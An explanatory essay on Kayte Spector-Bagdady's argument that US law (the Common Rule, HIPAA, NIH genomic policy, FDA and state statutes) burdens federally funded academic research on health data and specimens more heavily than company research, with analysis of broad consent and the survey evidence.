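# Kayte Spector-Bagdady on the Unequal Regulation of Research with Health Data

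## How US law classifies research on existing health data

Kayte Spector-Bagdady, a lawyer and bioethicist at the University of Michigan, argues in *Governing secondary research use of health data and specimens* (2021) that US law puts academic researchers at a disadvantage. Strict regulations govern federally funded researchers in academic medical centers (AMCs), which are hospital systems joined to medical schools, while different rules apply to companies that collect similar health data and specimens. She says this difference can entrench disparities and proposes that AMCs set their own standards.

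Spector-Bagdady has degrees in law and bioethics from the University of Pennsylvania and was an associate director of President Obama's bioethics commission, according to her profile at the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation (IHPI). At Michigan, she has been an associate professor of obstetrics and gynecology and interim co-director of the Center for Bioethics and Social Sciences in Medicine.

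### Why researchers reuse existing data

Secondary research reuses data or specimens first collected for another purpose, such as medical care or an earlier study. These might include tumor tissue in a hospital freezer, ten years of blood pressure readings in an electronic record, or the saliva that customers mail to a genetic testing company.

Genetic studies need large amounts of such material. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of people with and without a disease at about a million positions, looking for variants that are more common in people with the disease. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a million comparisons would produce about 50,000 false positives by chance. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by a million and accept only results with a p-value below 0.00000005. Most of the variants they are looking for raise the risk of disease only slightly,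 so detecting them at this threshold requires a very large sample.

Few academic laboratories can assemble a sample of that size themselves. *The Genetic Data Market* (Spector-Bagdady, 2025) draws on 23 interviews with US academic geneticists and a survey of almost 300 more. One interviewee called collecting data "one of the most horrific experiences known to man." Spector-Bagdady found that geneticists without access to existing databases often lack the statistical power to test their hypotheses.

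Medical AI also needs large amounts of health data, since models learn from scans, clinical notes and test results. The make-up of a collection matters as well as its size. Spector-Bagdady cites a 2020 finding that over 70% of AI algorithms were trained on health data from just three states: California, Massachusetts and New York. In a leading catalog of genome-wide studies, 78% of participants have European ancestry and 2.4% have African ancestry. Risk scores built on such data may predict poorly for people who are underrepresented in it.

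Hospitals hold the most detailed clinical records, partly because insurers often pay clinicians to write them. Companies also hold health data. The genetic testing company 23andMe has over 15 million customers, most of whom have consented to research, and the data company IQVIA reports about 400 million anonymous patient records. The law that governs a study of such data depends mainly on who funds the study, who holds the data and whether the data identify anyone, and very little on the scientific question.

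### The Common Rule

The Common Rule is a set of regulations that protects human subjects in research conducted or funded by the federal agencies that have adopted it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces the current text, from a revision issued in January 2017, in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). To determine what the rule requires of a study, an investigator has to answer five questions in order: whether the work is research, whether it has the necessary federal connection, whether it involves a human subject, whether it is exempt and, if not, whether consent can be waived.

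Research means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." A hospital that reviews its infection rates only to improve cleaning on one ward is generally not doing research in this sense, even if its statistics would be suitable for a journal article. The definition also excludes journalism and history about particular people, public health surveillance, criminal investigations and authorized national security work.

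The rule usually applies because a study has federal funding. A university that accepts a federal grant for research on human subjects must give the funding agency a written assurance that it will follow the rule. Unless the study is exempt, work cannot start until the university certifies that an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research with human subjects, has approved it. The rule defines "institution" to include private entities, so a company with a federal grant for such research has the same duties. A company that pays for research on its own database does not, however sensitive the data. The federal requirement also does not automatically apply to a professor's foundation-funded study, though many universities have policies that apply similar standards to all their research.

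Much secondary research does not count as human subjects research because of how the law defines a human subject. A living individual is a human subject if the investigator obtains information or specimens by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses, studies or analyzes them. A living individual is also a human subject if the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates the person's identifiable private information or identifiable specimens. Medical records count as private information, and they are identifiable if the investigator knows, or could readily find out, whose they are.

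Suppose a geneticist with a federal grant wants 5,000 blood samples. Under the Common Rule, whether she has human subjects depends on how she gets the samples, even if the blood and the experiment are the same. She has 5,000 human subjects if she draws the blood herself, because she interacts with them, or if she takes leftover tubes from the hospital laboratory with the names still on them, because the specimens are identifiable. If the laboratory removes the names and keeps no link to them, she has no human subjects, and the Common Rule requires neither IRB approval nor consent.

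Many laboratories replace each name with a code and keep the key. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) addresses this practice in *Coded Private Information or Biospecimens Used in Research* (2018). Broadly, research on coded material involves no human subject if nobody collected the material for the current study by interacting with the people it came from, and if the investigator cannot readily identify them, for example because an agreement bars the laboratory from releasing the key. This could change, because the regulation requires agencies to reexamine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years.

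Research that does involve human subjects may still be exempt from most of the rule. One exemption covers secondary research on identifiable data or specimens that are already public. *Exempting low-risk health and medical research from ethics reviews*, a comparison of four countries, describes three others for the United States. The first applies if an investigator records the information so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, and does not contact them or try to re-identify them. The second applies to federal agencies studying information that the government gathered for purposes other than research. The third covers the analysis of identifiable health information when HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, already regulates its use. An AMC can therefore study its own patients' named records without full Common Rule review, as long as it meets HIPAA's conditions. Further exemptions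 depend on broad consent, a single permission for unspecified future research.

If no exemption fits, the investigator needs either the subjects' consent or a waiver. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019), an IRB can grant a waiver only if it finds and documents that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
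- if the research uses identifiable data or specimens, the researchers could not practicably carry it out without using them in identifiable form;
- the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare; and
- the subjects will receive additional pertinent information after taking part, whenever appropriate.

Minimal risk means that the likelihood and size of any harm or discomfort are no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. Studies of old records often meet that standard, so practicability is harder to show. A researcher with 50,000 charts from the 1990s can argue that many of the patients have moved or died and that those who reply will differ from the rest. She must also explain why she could not use charts without identifying information, a requirement added in the 2017 revision.

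HHS may loosen these provisions. It wrote in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it was considering revising the Common Rule, including by expanding exemptions for certain low-risk research. In October, Avi Blizovsky (2026) reported in the Israeli science magazine *Hayadan* that the plan was still a statement of intent and had no full text of the new exemptions. It is not yet clear how much secondary research they would cover.

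### The HIPAA Privacy Rule

Unlike the Common Rule, which applies based on federal funding, the HIPAA Privacy Rule applies based on who holds the data. It covers health plans, the clearinghouses that process claims, and health care providers that bill electronically, including nearly every hospital. It also covers contractors that handle identifiable health information for them. Drug companies, fitness apps and direct-to-consumer genetic testing companies are usually none of these, so HIPAA does not govern the information they gather from their own customers.

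A hospital may use a patient's identifiable information for treatment, billing and running the hospital without asking permission. Research generally requires the patient's signed authorization. The main exception is a waiver from an IRB or a similar body called a privacy board. The criteria for a waiver are close to those of the Common Rule but focus on risk to privacy. A hospital can also release a "limited data set," which omits names and other direct identifiers but keeps dates and some geographic detail. The recipient must sign an agreement that restricts how the data can be used and forbids re-identifying patients.

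De-identification removes the need for any of this, because the Privacy Rule does not apply to de-identified data. A hospital can de-identify records in two ways:

- **Safe harbor.** The hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, record numbers, full-face photographs, most geographic units smaller than a state and all dates about the patient except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify the patient.
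- **Expert determination.** A person with suitable statistical training concludes, and documents, that the risk of a recipient identifying anyone is very small, even if the recipient combines the data with other information reasonably available.

The safe harbor list does not mention DNA sequence by name, although a genome is unique to its owner (identical twins aside).

HIPAA and the Common Rule define identifiability differently. Research on a file with admission dates but no names may not involve human subjects under the Common Rule, because the investigator cannot readily tell who the patients are. The same file may still fail HIPAA's safe harbor test because of the dates. A university researcher using it can therefore be subject to HIPAA but not the Common Rule.

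Under a separate rule, a hospital may not disclose identifiable information in return for direct or indirect payment unless the patient has signed an authorization that mentions the payment. There is an exception for research, but the hospital may charge only a reasonable fee to cover the cost of preparing and sending the data. The rule does not apply to de-identified data, which a hospital can sell at any price.

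One lawsuit came close to testing the limit. Spector-Bagdady described it in a 2021 talk for the NIH Collaboratory, a federal research program, titled *Data Sharing and Privacy and Consent Implications for the Collaboratory*. The University of Chicago had given Google the records of all its adult patients over a five-year period for machine learning work, and described them as de-identified. A patient named Dinerstein sued, contending among other things that the university had received more than a cost-based fee. The university had obtained a perpetual license to use the resulting models, and the judge wrote that this "appears to qualify as direct or indirect remuneration," which suggests that access to a trained model can count as payment. But the remark did not decide the case, which she dismissed in 2020 for failure to state a valid claim. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so enforcement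 rests mostly with HHS.

HHS released a revised Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, which takes effect on 19 January 2027 and requires compliance by 19 July 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*). The main changes listed in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) are a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, free transfers to personal health apps and wider sharing with social services. None of these changes affects research authorization, de-identification or sale. The app transfers could still matter for research, because HIPAA does not cover records in an app that the patient has chosen unless the developer is working for the hospital or insurer. Faster and cheaper transfers may therefore give companies outside the rule more clinical records.

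### Laws that reach companies outside both rules

A company with no federal grant and no HIPAA duties must still satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it wants to sell a drug or medical device. The FDA's own regulations on consent and IRB review cover clinical investigations of the products it regulates, regardless of who funds them. In 2023, a final FDA rule allowed IRBs to waive consent for certain minimal-risk investigations on five criteria consistent with those of the revised Common Rule. For device studies, the FDA defines a subject more broadly than the Common Rule does, including anyone whose specimen is used to test the device, even if the specimen can't be traced to that person.

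The FDA's regulations apply only when there is a product to investigate. A company searching its own database for promising drug targets is not yet testing a product on anyone, so the regulations do not cover that work. In *The Genetic Data Market*, Spector-Bagdady attributes the light oversight of academic work with large technology companies partly to the FDA's limited authority over devices, and over AI in particular. She adds that the agency had authorized about 1,000 AI-enabled devices, that its leaders had expressed concern about their capacity to review so many, and that it had recently lost almost 20% of its workforce.

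Consumer protection law applies more widely but imposes fewer requirements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which include breaking a published privacy promise. In 2023 it brought a case against the genetic testing company 1Health, formerly Vitagene, partly because the company had changed its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it already held. A company that discloses its research plans in its terms of service and keeps to them is much less likely to face FTC action. The FTC's general authority includes no equivalent of IRB review.

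State law fills some of the gaps in federal law. Wolf, Hammack and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Participants in Genomic Research*, call the mixture of federal and state law a "web of protections," and how much protection a person has depends on where they live. California's Genetic Information Privacy Act, in force since 2022, requires consumer genetic testing companies to get express consent to use a customer's data and separate consent to pass the data or the sample to a third party. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers more than genetic data. It requires a signed authorization before anyone sells a consumer's health data, and it lets consumers sue. Both statutes exclude de-identified data, so a company in either state can remove identifiers from its records and use them for research without getting further consent from its customers.

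## What the revised Common Rule changed, and how broad consent works

The Common Rule changed little between 1991, when 15 federal departments and agencies adopted it, and its revision in 2017. HHS began the revision in July 2011 with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for comment issued before an agency proposes regulatory text. In September 2015, HHS and 15 other departments and agencies published a full proposal. The final rule, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), appeared in the Federal Register on 19 January 2017, the day before President Obama left office. The agencies first required compliance by January 2018 and later moved the date to January 2019.

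The agencies dropped two parts of the 2015 proposal that would have changed how academic and commercial research compare. One would have brought all human specimens under the rule, including those with no identifying information. The other would have extended the rule to some clinical trials without federal funding.

### The proposal to cover all specimens

In *Secondary Research with Biospecimens and Data Under the Revised Common Rule*, the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch (2018) links the specimen proposal to several public disputes. In the 1950s, researchers at Johns Hopkins grew a valuable cell line from Henrietta Lacks's tumor without her knowledge, and a bestselling book made the case famous in 2010. Parents sued states over research on blood spots left over from newborn screening, and the states agreed in settlements to destroy stored samples. Members of the Havasupai Tribe gave blood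 for a diabetes study in 1990, and researchers later used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. Arizona State University paid to settle the tribe's lawsuit and returned the specimens.

The 2015 proposal would have made people human subjects whenever an investigator used their specimens, even if nobody could trace the specimens to them, so removing the names from leftover blood would no longer have taken a study outside the rule. Investigators would nearly always have needed consent, because an IRB could have waived it only if there were compelling scientific reasons to use those specimens and specimens with consent could not be used instead.

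De-identified data would have stayed outside the rule, so an investigator would have needed consent to study a de-identified blood sample but not to study the genome sequence a laboratory had already obtained from it. Lynch questions this "biospecimen exceptionalism," since the risks of research on specimens come from the data associated with them. The agencies also asked for comment on two narrower versions. Alternative A would have covered only whole genome sequencing, and Alternative B would have covered any technology that produces information unique to one person.

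Since the Common Rule mostly applies to federally funded research, the proposal would have widened the difference that Spector-Bagdady criticizes. A professor with a federal grant would have needed consent to study anonymous tissue, while a company studying the same tissue with its own money generally would not have.

In her 2021 talk for the NIH Collaboratory, Spector-Bagdady counted 1,520 comments on this proposal, out of roughly 2,000 submitted, and found that about 1,480 (97%) opposed it. The government reported lower figures in the Federal Register. Almost half of more than 2,100 comments addressed the new definition of a human subject, and 80% of those opposed it. The government treated comments on the definition separately from comments on its consequences for consent and waivers, which may explain some of the difference.

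Many opponents worried more that hospitals would fail to ask for consent than that patients would refuse it. An employee of California's health department reported that when the state tried to get consent for research on newborn blood spots, staff asked only 52% of new parents, 90% of whom agreed. The state would have had consent for about 47% of newborns, although very few parents had refused. Other commenters expected community hospitals to stop collecting specimens rather than pay for a consent and tracking system, which would leave rural, poor and minority patients underrepresented. People with desmoid tumors, which are rare and sometimes life-threatening, feared losing access to the few tissue samples available for research. Another objection concerned privacy, because hospitals would have to keep specimens linked to names to track each person's consent.

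The agencies had justified the proposal by arguing that most people wanted to be asked. They abandoned it in the final rule, writing that the comments "raise sufficient questions about this premise." They also argued that the existing rule already discouraged misuse, because a federally funded investigator who re-identified a specimen would be doing human subjects research without IRB approval. That deterrent does not apply to a company outside the Common Rule.

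The comments are weaker evidence of what the public wants than the agencies' reasoning suggests. Lynch cautions that the commenters were not necessarily representative, and reports that members of the general public who did not identify themselves as patients were divided. She also cites a review of studies involving more than 100,000 people, which found that people generally want to decide whether researchers use their specimens, though most do not mind the details of later studies. A person can hold that view and still oppose an expensive scheme to carry it out. In *Implementing Regulatory Broad Consent Under the Revised Common Rule*, Lynch, Wolf and Barnes (2019) note a related criticism that the agencies relied on the weight of public comment instead of engaging directly with the ethical issues.

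When agencies periodically review what "identifiable" means, they must also consider whether particular technologies generate identifiable information. Lynch calls the definition "unstable" for this reason. If agencies decided that sequencing makes a specimen identifiable, the result would be close to the abandoned Alternative A.

### The proposal to cover trials without federal funding

The proposal on clinical trials would have applied the Common Rule to a trial without federal funding if the FDA did not already regulate it and it took place at a US institution that received federal support for other nonexempt research on human subjects. The agencies chose this indirect approach because they have no statutory authority to apply the rule to all research in the country and can only attach conditions to federal money.

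Even if adopted, the proposal would have done little to bring industry under the same rules as universities. It would not have covered companies without federal grants or drug trials under FDA supervision. It also would not have covered secondary research, such as a company's analysis of its customers' stored DNA, because the definition of a clinical trial requires investigators to assign people to an intervention.

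Only about 70 comments discussed the proposal, and a slim majority opposed it. Most universities and medical centers opposed it, while most professional associations and advocacy groups supported it. Critics said that institutions likely to run such trials already required IRB review, and that some small organizations might refuse federal funds to avoid the rule. Some also pointed out that the real gap, which only Congress could close, was at facilities with no federal funding.

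The agencies agreed that the scheme was too complicated. They had meant to reach the riskiest research, but their definition of a clinical trial also included many low-risk studies, such as student projects in the behavioral sciences. They considered limiting the extension to trials with more than minimal risk, but concluded that institutions would then have to assess the risk of many studies just to find out whether the rule applied.

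However, the agencies also announced that they planned to stop letting institutions voluntarily extend their written assurances to research without federal funding. Institutions may still require IRB review of such research under their own policies, and commenters said almost all did.

### The HIPAA exemption and the new disclosures

The revised rule added an exemption for research that HIPAA already regulates. The agencies considered HIPAA's protections adequate for this work and thought it "unduly burdensome and confusing" to apply the Common Rule's protections as well. Some commenters disagreed, arguing that a HIPAA privacy board has a narrower task than an IRB and that HIPAA was never meant to replace ethical and scientific review.

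Walch-Patterson (2020), of the Ochsner Clinic Foundation's research protection program, writes in *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* that the change lets many medical record reviews qualify as exempt. This reduces the burden on AMCs, but investigators may still need a board to approve a HIPAA waiver. The exemption applies only when HIPAA regulates the investigator's own use of the information, which excludes many researchers outside hospitals and health plans. It also covers only the collection and analysis of information, so it is more useful for studying charts than for running new tests on tissue.

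For research that does require consent, the revised rule added several disclosures. When appropriate, the consent form must state that the person's specimens may be used for commercial profit, even with identifiers removed, and whether the person will share in that profit. One commenter had compared research without consent to taking someone's land, house or arm, and some had asked for a share of the profits, but the rule does not require anyone to share them. A sample form in Spector-Bagdady's NIH Collaboratory talk includes the sentence, "You will not have rights to these discoveries or any proceeds from them."

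The form must also disclose whether researchers might remove identifiers and reuse the material without asking again. Patients whose leftover tissue comes from ordinary surgery may never see a research consent form, so they may receive neither disclosure. Lynch points out that the revision therefore informs study participants but leaves many patients as uninformed as before.

### How broad consent works

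Broad consent began as part of the proposal to require consent for research with nearly all specimens. It was meant to give investigators a practical way to get that consent without contacting everyone again before each study. The agencies dropped the proposal but kept broad consent as an option. It now applies only to identifiable data and specimens originally collected for another purpose.

**The consent form.** Broad consent shares some elements with ordinary research consent, including the risks, the benefits, the limits of confidentiality and the right to refuse or withdraw without penalty. When appropriate, it must also cover commercial profit and whole genome sequencing. In addition, the form must describe:

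- the types of research that may take place, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit them;
- the data or specimens involved, whether the institution might share them, and the types of institutions or researchers that might use them;
- how long storage and research use may continue, which can be indefinitely;
- the fact that the person will not learn the details of particular studies, and might have refused some of them, unless the institution plans to provide those details;
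- the fact that the person may not receive clinically relevant results, unless the institution will always disclose them; and
- whom to contact with questions or about a research-related harm.

With broad consent, an institution can store identifiable material for research under an exemption from most of the Common Rule. An IRB first does a limited review to check that the consent form and process meet the requirements and that the institution has documented the consent. If the institution moves the material into a research repository, or otherwise changes how it is stored for research purposes, the IRB also checks the privacy safeguards.

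**Research use.** A second exemption covers each later study. The IRB checks the privacy safeguards again and decides whether the study falls within the scope of the consent. Consent for diabetes research, for instance, would not cover a study of schizophrenia. If the investigator plans to return individual results to participants, the study does not qualify for the exemption, but it can still go through ordinary IRB review and rely on broad consent.

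If a person refuses broad consent, an IRB cannot later waive consent for research on that person's identifiable data or specimens. The institution therefore has to record each refusal, as well as each agreement and its terms, and keep those records for as long as it holds the material.

The rule does not define refusal or specify which institutions a refusal binds. In 2017, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) advised HHS that only an express refusal should count. An IRB could still waive consent for someone who never replied, just as it could for someone who was never asked. SACHRP reasoned that silence may reflect indifference or inertia, and that treating it as refusal would encourage researchers to seek waivers instead of asking for consent. It also advised that a refusal should bind only the institutions and researchers named in the form, since a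 person who distrusts one hospital might trust another.

Before 2018, institutions often used consent forms that mentioned future research in general terms. People called these "broad consent" too, but the old rule did not define them, and they gave no access to the new exemptions. SACHRP considered that such forms remain valid for research if they describe future uses in enough detail. The main routes to secondary research differ as follows:

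| Route | What the person decides | What an IRB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Study-specific consent | Whether to allow one described study | The study and its consent process |
| Broad consent under the revised rule | Whether to allow a described range of future studies | Privacy safeguards and whether the study fits the consent, if exempt |
| Older "broad" forms | Whether to allow future research, in the institution's own terms | The study, including whether the form gives adequate consent for it |
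| Waiver of consent | Nothing | The study and the waiver criteria |
| De-identification | Nothing | Nothing |

Broad consent may not protect people better than a waiver. The agencies argued that it does, because it lets people refuse, while a waiver allows research without their knowledge. Lynch, discussing the 2015 proposal, pointed out that before granting a waiver, an IRB must consider each study and whether it would harm the interests of the people concerned. Limited review omits most of that assessment. Lynch also doubted that the proposed broad consent would have prevented the Havasupai dispute, in which the consent forms described research on the causes of "behavioral and medical disorders." SACHRP suggested that IRBs also check whether a study would shock the communities that had consented, but the rule does not require this.

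### A hospital biobank's choice

Suppose a hospital wants to store leftover tissue from 10,000 surgical patients for research and asks all of them for broad consent. Six thousand agree, 500 refuse and 3,500 do not reply.

The hospital can use the 6,000 agreeing patients' tissue with their names attached in any study the form allows. For the 500 who refused, SACHRP's guidance describes three options. The hospital can destroy the identifiable material if other laws allow, keep it only for non-research purposes such as quality improvement, or remove the identifiers and use it in research anyway. For the 3,500 who did not reply, an investigator can apply for a waiver under SACHRP's interpretation, but the study protocol must treat them as a separate group. If HHS counted silence as refusal, a waiver would be unavailable for 4,000 patients instead of 500.

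If the hospital instead asks nobody and de-identifies all 10,000 samples, the Common Rule requires no consent form, IRB review or record of refusals. Researchers can use every sample, including those of the 500 people who would have refused. The hospital may keep a key linking samples to records, as long as researchers cannot obtain it. If a study needs names, an investigator can ask an IRB for a waiver of consent covering all 10,000 patients, because none has refused.

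Asking for broad consent costs the hospital money and can reduce the material available to it. SACHRP expected that health systems without fully connected medical records would be unable to track consents and refusals without significant error. It thought broad consent would work best for well-defined groups, such as people who join a biobank for future research, or study participants who can agree to further uses at the same time. Lynch adds that broad consent is most useful when researchers need identifiers but cannot meet the criteria for a waiver.

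### Uptake and proposals for further change

Early commentators expected few institutions to choose broad consent. *Regulating Research with Biospecimens under the Revised Common Rule* (2017) welcomed the removal of the stricter specimen rules but called celebration "premature." Lynch, Wolf and Barnes predicted that researchers and institutions would be unlikely to use broad consent, and set out questions for empirical research on it. Walch-Patterson reported in 2020 that many institutions found the requirements too burdensome because of the cost of tracking software and staff training. Her evidence, which she described as anecdotal, supports the prediction but doesn't show how many institutions use broad consent.

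HHS plans to expand the exemptions for low-risk research. If more studies of identifiable records became exempt without any consent, institutions would have even less reason to ask for broad consent. Wider exemptions would reduce the burden on federally funded researchers but would not place new duties on companies outside the Common Rule. Congress could impose such duties, as some commenters on the 2015 proposal suggested. In September 2025, however, Spector-Bagdady wrote that improved health privacy legislation "seems unlikely to be effective now," citing a Trump administration order that she said prohibits federal agencies from assessing AI models for biases such as racism and sexism.

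## The argument that academic researchers carry the heavier burden

Spector-Bagdady (2020) argued against this division of duties in *Best practices from the field*, a talk to a digital health group at the National Academy of Medicine. The argument is that US law governs data and specimens by how someone obtained them, but the people who contribute them care about how others use them. Material obtained in different ways is put to similar uses, and neither regulators nor the market has resolved the mismatch.

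Spector-Bagdady said in her 2021 NIH Collaboratory talk that the rules respond poorly to the risks and benefits of secondary research. In her article of the same year, she argued that academic medical centers are at a disadvantage to industry in gathering the large datasets that such research needs. Few people would dispute her description of the law, but her claims about what contributors want and why industry has more data need evidence.

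### One genetic result, three sets of rules

Suppose a woman carries a harmful variant in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer. If a consumer testing company, a hospital and a university study each find it, all three hold the same information about her.

The company tested saliva she mailed in. WEDI's *Direct to Consumer Genetic Testing Protect Health Data Fact Sheet* notes that HIPAA does not cover such companies, so her protection comes mainly from the terms of service, the FTC and state law. Few customers read the terms. In her 2020 talk, Spector-Bagdady cited Yannis Bakos and colleagues (2014), who found that about one consumer in 1,000 clicked on a website's terms of service and that the median reading time was 29 seconds. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Why Data Silos Need Uniform Disclosure Regulations* reports another of her examples, a company that offered genetic tests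 to spectators at an American football game. It disclosed the research use of their data in terms that ran to about a dozen single-spaced pages.

HIPAA protects a patient's hospital file as long as the file identifies her. The hospital can use the file for research with her authorization or a waiver, or it can remove the identifiers and sell the data without telling her. A private laboratory may also have a copy of her genetic data, because hospitals often send genetic tests out for analysis. In *A Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Spector-Bagdady, Ryan and colleagues report that the testing company generally counts as the owner of the resulting data, even if federal insurance paid for the test.

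If the university's study has a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, the researchers need IRB approval and, unless the IRB waives it, the woman's consent. HIPAA may apply too. According to the National Academies' *Returning Individual Research Results to Participants* (2018), it covers a research laboratory that functions as part of a larger covered entity, such as an AMC.

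NIH imposes two duties that the Common Rule does not. Under its 2014 Genomic Data Sharing Policy, investigators who use NIH money to generate large-scale genomic data must ask for consent to future research use and sharing, even if the specimens carry no names. They must also deposit the data in an approved repository by the time they publish their first article on it.

If all three organizations remove the identifiers, a drug company could combine the files, and neither HIPAA nor the Common Rule would require anyone to ask the woman. But under NIH policy, any limits in her consent should still apply to the university's file after it is shared. In most states, she therefore has the strongest right to be asked about the university's file, which is also the only one that its holder has to share with other researchers.

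### What contributors object to

Spector-Bagdady's main evidence that people care how their data are used comes from two surveys. Reshma Jagsi and colleagues (2017) asked patients with cancer about health systems that routinely learn from patients' records. According to the NIH Collaboratory talk, 9% were uncomfortable with university researchers having access to de-identified medical information, compared with 16% for drug companies and 48% for insurance companies. The type of information was the same each time, so the differences reflect who would use it and why. About 35% of participants thought specific consent was necessary even for secondary research, as did 48% of Black and Hispanic participants.

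Raymond De Vries and colleagues (2016) studied "non-welfare interests," a person's moral concerns about what research is for, apart from any risk to that person. In their survey, 68% agreed to blanket consent, which allows any future research, but 70.4% were unwilling to donate when presented with a specific controversial study. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 38% of respondents agreed to blanket consent but were unwilling to donate when presented with a controversial study.

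These results support the claim that use matters, but they do not match the legal divide between universities and companies well. In Jagsi's survey, discomfort with drug companies and with universities differed by only seven percentage points, and large majorities were not uncomfortable with either. Insurers caused far more concern. The De Vries result depends on controversial scenarios, and most secondary research is not controversial. In the larger review that Lynch cited, most people wanted to be asked but did not mind the details of later studies.

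The 2020 talk also cites a contrasting study by Kirsten Ostherr and colleagues (2017), which found that people expressed "little concern" about sharing health data with the companies that sold them devices or apps, but "significant resistance" to sharing it for scientific study. Their comfort seems to have depended partly on their existing relationship with the company.

How someone obtained the data can also matter for reasons unrelated to risk. A patient tells a doctor about an addiction because treatment may depend on it, whereas a customer buys an ancestry test by choice. The patient has a stronger claim to confidentiality, even if both records end up with the same company. Lawmakers therefore still have reason to consider the source of the data, even if the surveys lead them to regulate its use.

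### How data from different sources end up together

The evidence that academic and commercial data mix is stronger. In *Assessing genetic relationships between academia and industry*, Spector-Bagdady describes a search for published studies that used privately owned or generated human genetic data. She and her colleagues found 181 from 2011 to 2017, with the annual number rising from 4 to 57. Most had at least one academic author, and 95% of those analyzed data that a company already held. NIH helped fund 45% of the articles. In 43%, it was hard to tell what kind of consent the data contributors had given.

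Material also moves from universities to companies, which sometimes surprises the people involved. Spector-Bagdady and colleagues interviewed patients and clinicians in a cancer sequencing study whose consent form said that outside companies might profit from the results. When asked about commercial use, one patient did not remember the form and spoke of calling a lawyer. A clinician said, "I hope we aren't selling it to 23 and Me!"

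Spector-Bagdady argues that because the uses are similar, the law's distinctions do not reflect differences in risk. The human subjects regulations address harms she calls "individual, physical, and profound," such as an injury from an experimental drug. Secondary research is more likely to expose private information, contribute to a biased algorithm or serve a purpose the contributor finds wrong. The individual bears these risks, while the benefits go to whoever holds the data or to society.

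Her clearest example is pragmatic clinical trials, which compare treatments during ordinary care. An IRB may waive consent for such a trial because taking part adds only minimal risk. The patients may then not know that they are in a study. The IRB's finding of minimal risk concerned the trial, but in practice it also means that nobody asks patients about later uses of their data, some of which may be highly sensitive. Researchers can still share the data once they have removed the identifiers, just as they could if every patient had agreed.

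### Where the legal gap remains

The heavier rules do not apply to much academic research. The Common Rule does not cover de-identified data, whether an AMC or a company holds them, and the HIPAA-based exemption covers many studies of records that identify patients. Spector-Bagdady acknowledges in *Sharing Health Data and Biospecimens with Industry* that current regulations give organizations substantial discretion over sharing de-identified material. An AMC that studies its own de-identified charts therefore has about as much legal freedom as a data company.

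The gap between academic and commercial researchers is widest when they collect new samples or data. A university scientist who uses a federal grant to collect saliva from 5,000 people needs IRB approval and usually consent, while a company can collect and study saliva from 5,000 customers under its terms of service and state law. The gap also affects federally funded scientists who need identifiable records but work outside the hospitals and health plans that HIPAA regulates.

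NIH's genomic policy, which is separate from the Common Rule, creates a further gap. Federal agencies abandoned their 2015 plan to require consent for research with de-identified specimens, but NIH kept a similar requirement for the genomic research it funds. A geneticist who uses NIH money to sequence de-identified leftover blood generally needs the donors' consent, with exceptions only for "compelling scientific reasons." A company sequencing the same blood with its own money has no such federal duty. Spector-Bagdady and colleagues call the result "bifurcated" because the policy protects de-identified specimens but not de-identified data already derived from them.

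Spector-Bagdady notes in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* (2025) that company research regulated by the FDA is subject to rules much like those for university research. Companies can hire outside IRBs to review it, although one geneticist in the interview study worried that such boards face pressure to favor the company that pays them.

Universities also add to their own burden when they extend the Common Rule to research without federal money. The argument is therefore most accurate as a comparison between a federally funded scientist who collects new genetic data and a company that explores its own database before it has a product to test. It is much weaker as a general comparison between academia and industry.

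### Whether the rules explain industry's larger datasets

Private genetic databases are large. In February 2020, Spector-Bagdady compared 23andMe, which had 10 million customers, with All of Us, a federal research program that had medical record data from 112,000 participants and $2.16 billion in funding through 2026. All of Us was more diverse, with about 80% of its participants from groups underrepresented in biomedical research, while about 80% of 23andMe's customers were white and educated.

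To learn how academics experience the difference, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues interviewed 23 US academic geneticists between March and July 2020. They searched for articles published from 2017 to 2019 that used genomic data, then emailed the corresponding authors, 46% of whom responded. They chose the sample so that about half the participants had used a private database. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and the participants discussed 70 databases in all.

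Many of their complaints were about having to share data. Cleaning a dataset and preparing it for a repository takes technical skill, so the work often goes to junior researchers, who get little academic credit for it. One interviewee called mandatory sharing "a double-edged sword" because teams that collect data for everyone may have no time to analyze it themselves. Others feared that a competitor would use their data to publish first.

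NIH lets investigators budget for this work, but Spector-Bagdady points out that the grant does not grow, so money set aside for sharing is unavailable for analysis. Grants also tend to end before researchers publish their last papers and deposit their data. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) cites a 2022 survey by the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research institutions, on the cost of complying with NIH's latest data-sharing policy. Institutions with more than $100 million a year in federal research funds put the cost at nearly $1.4 million a year per institution, and smaller ones put it at just over $1 million. These figures are forecasts, since the policy took effect in January 2023.

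None of this shows that regulation gave companies their larger databases. One geneticist told the interviewers that consumer testing companies "leapfrog over everybody" because customers pay them to collect data, while academics have to keep reapplying for grants. A university freed from the Common Rule would still lack paying customers. The interviews and the later survey of almost 300 geneticists show that academic duties are burdensome, but neither measured what companies spend on compliance, so they don't show how much heavier the academic burden is.

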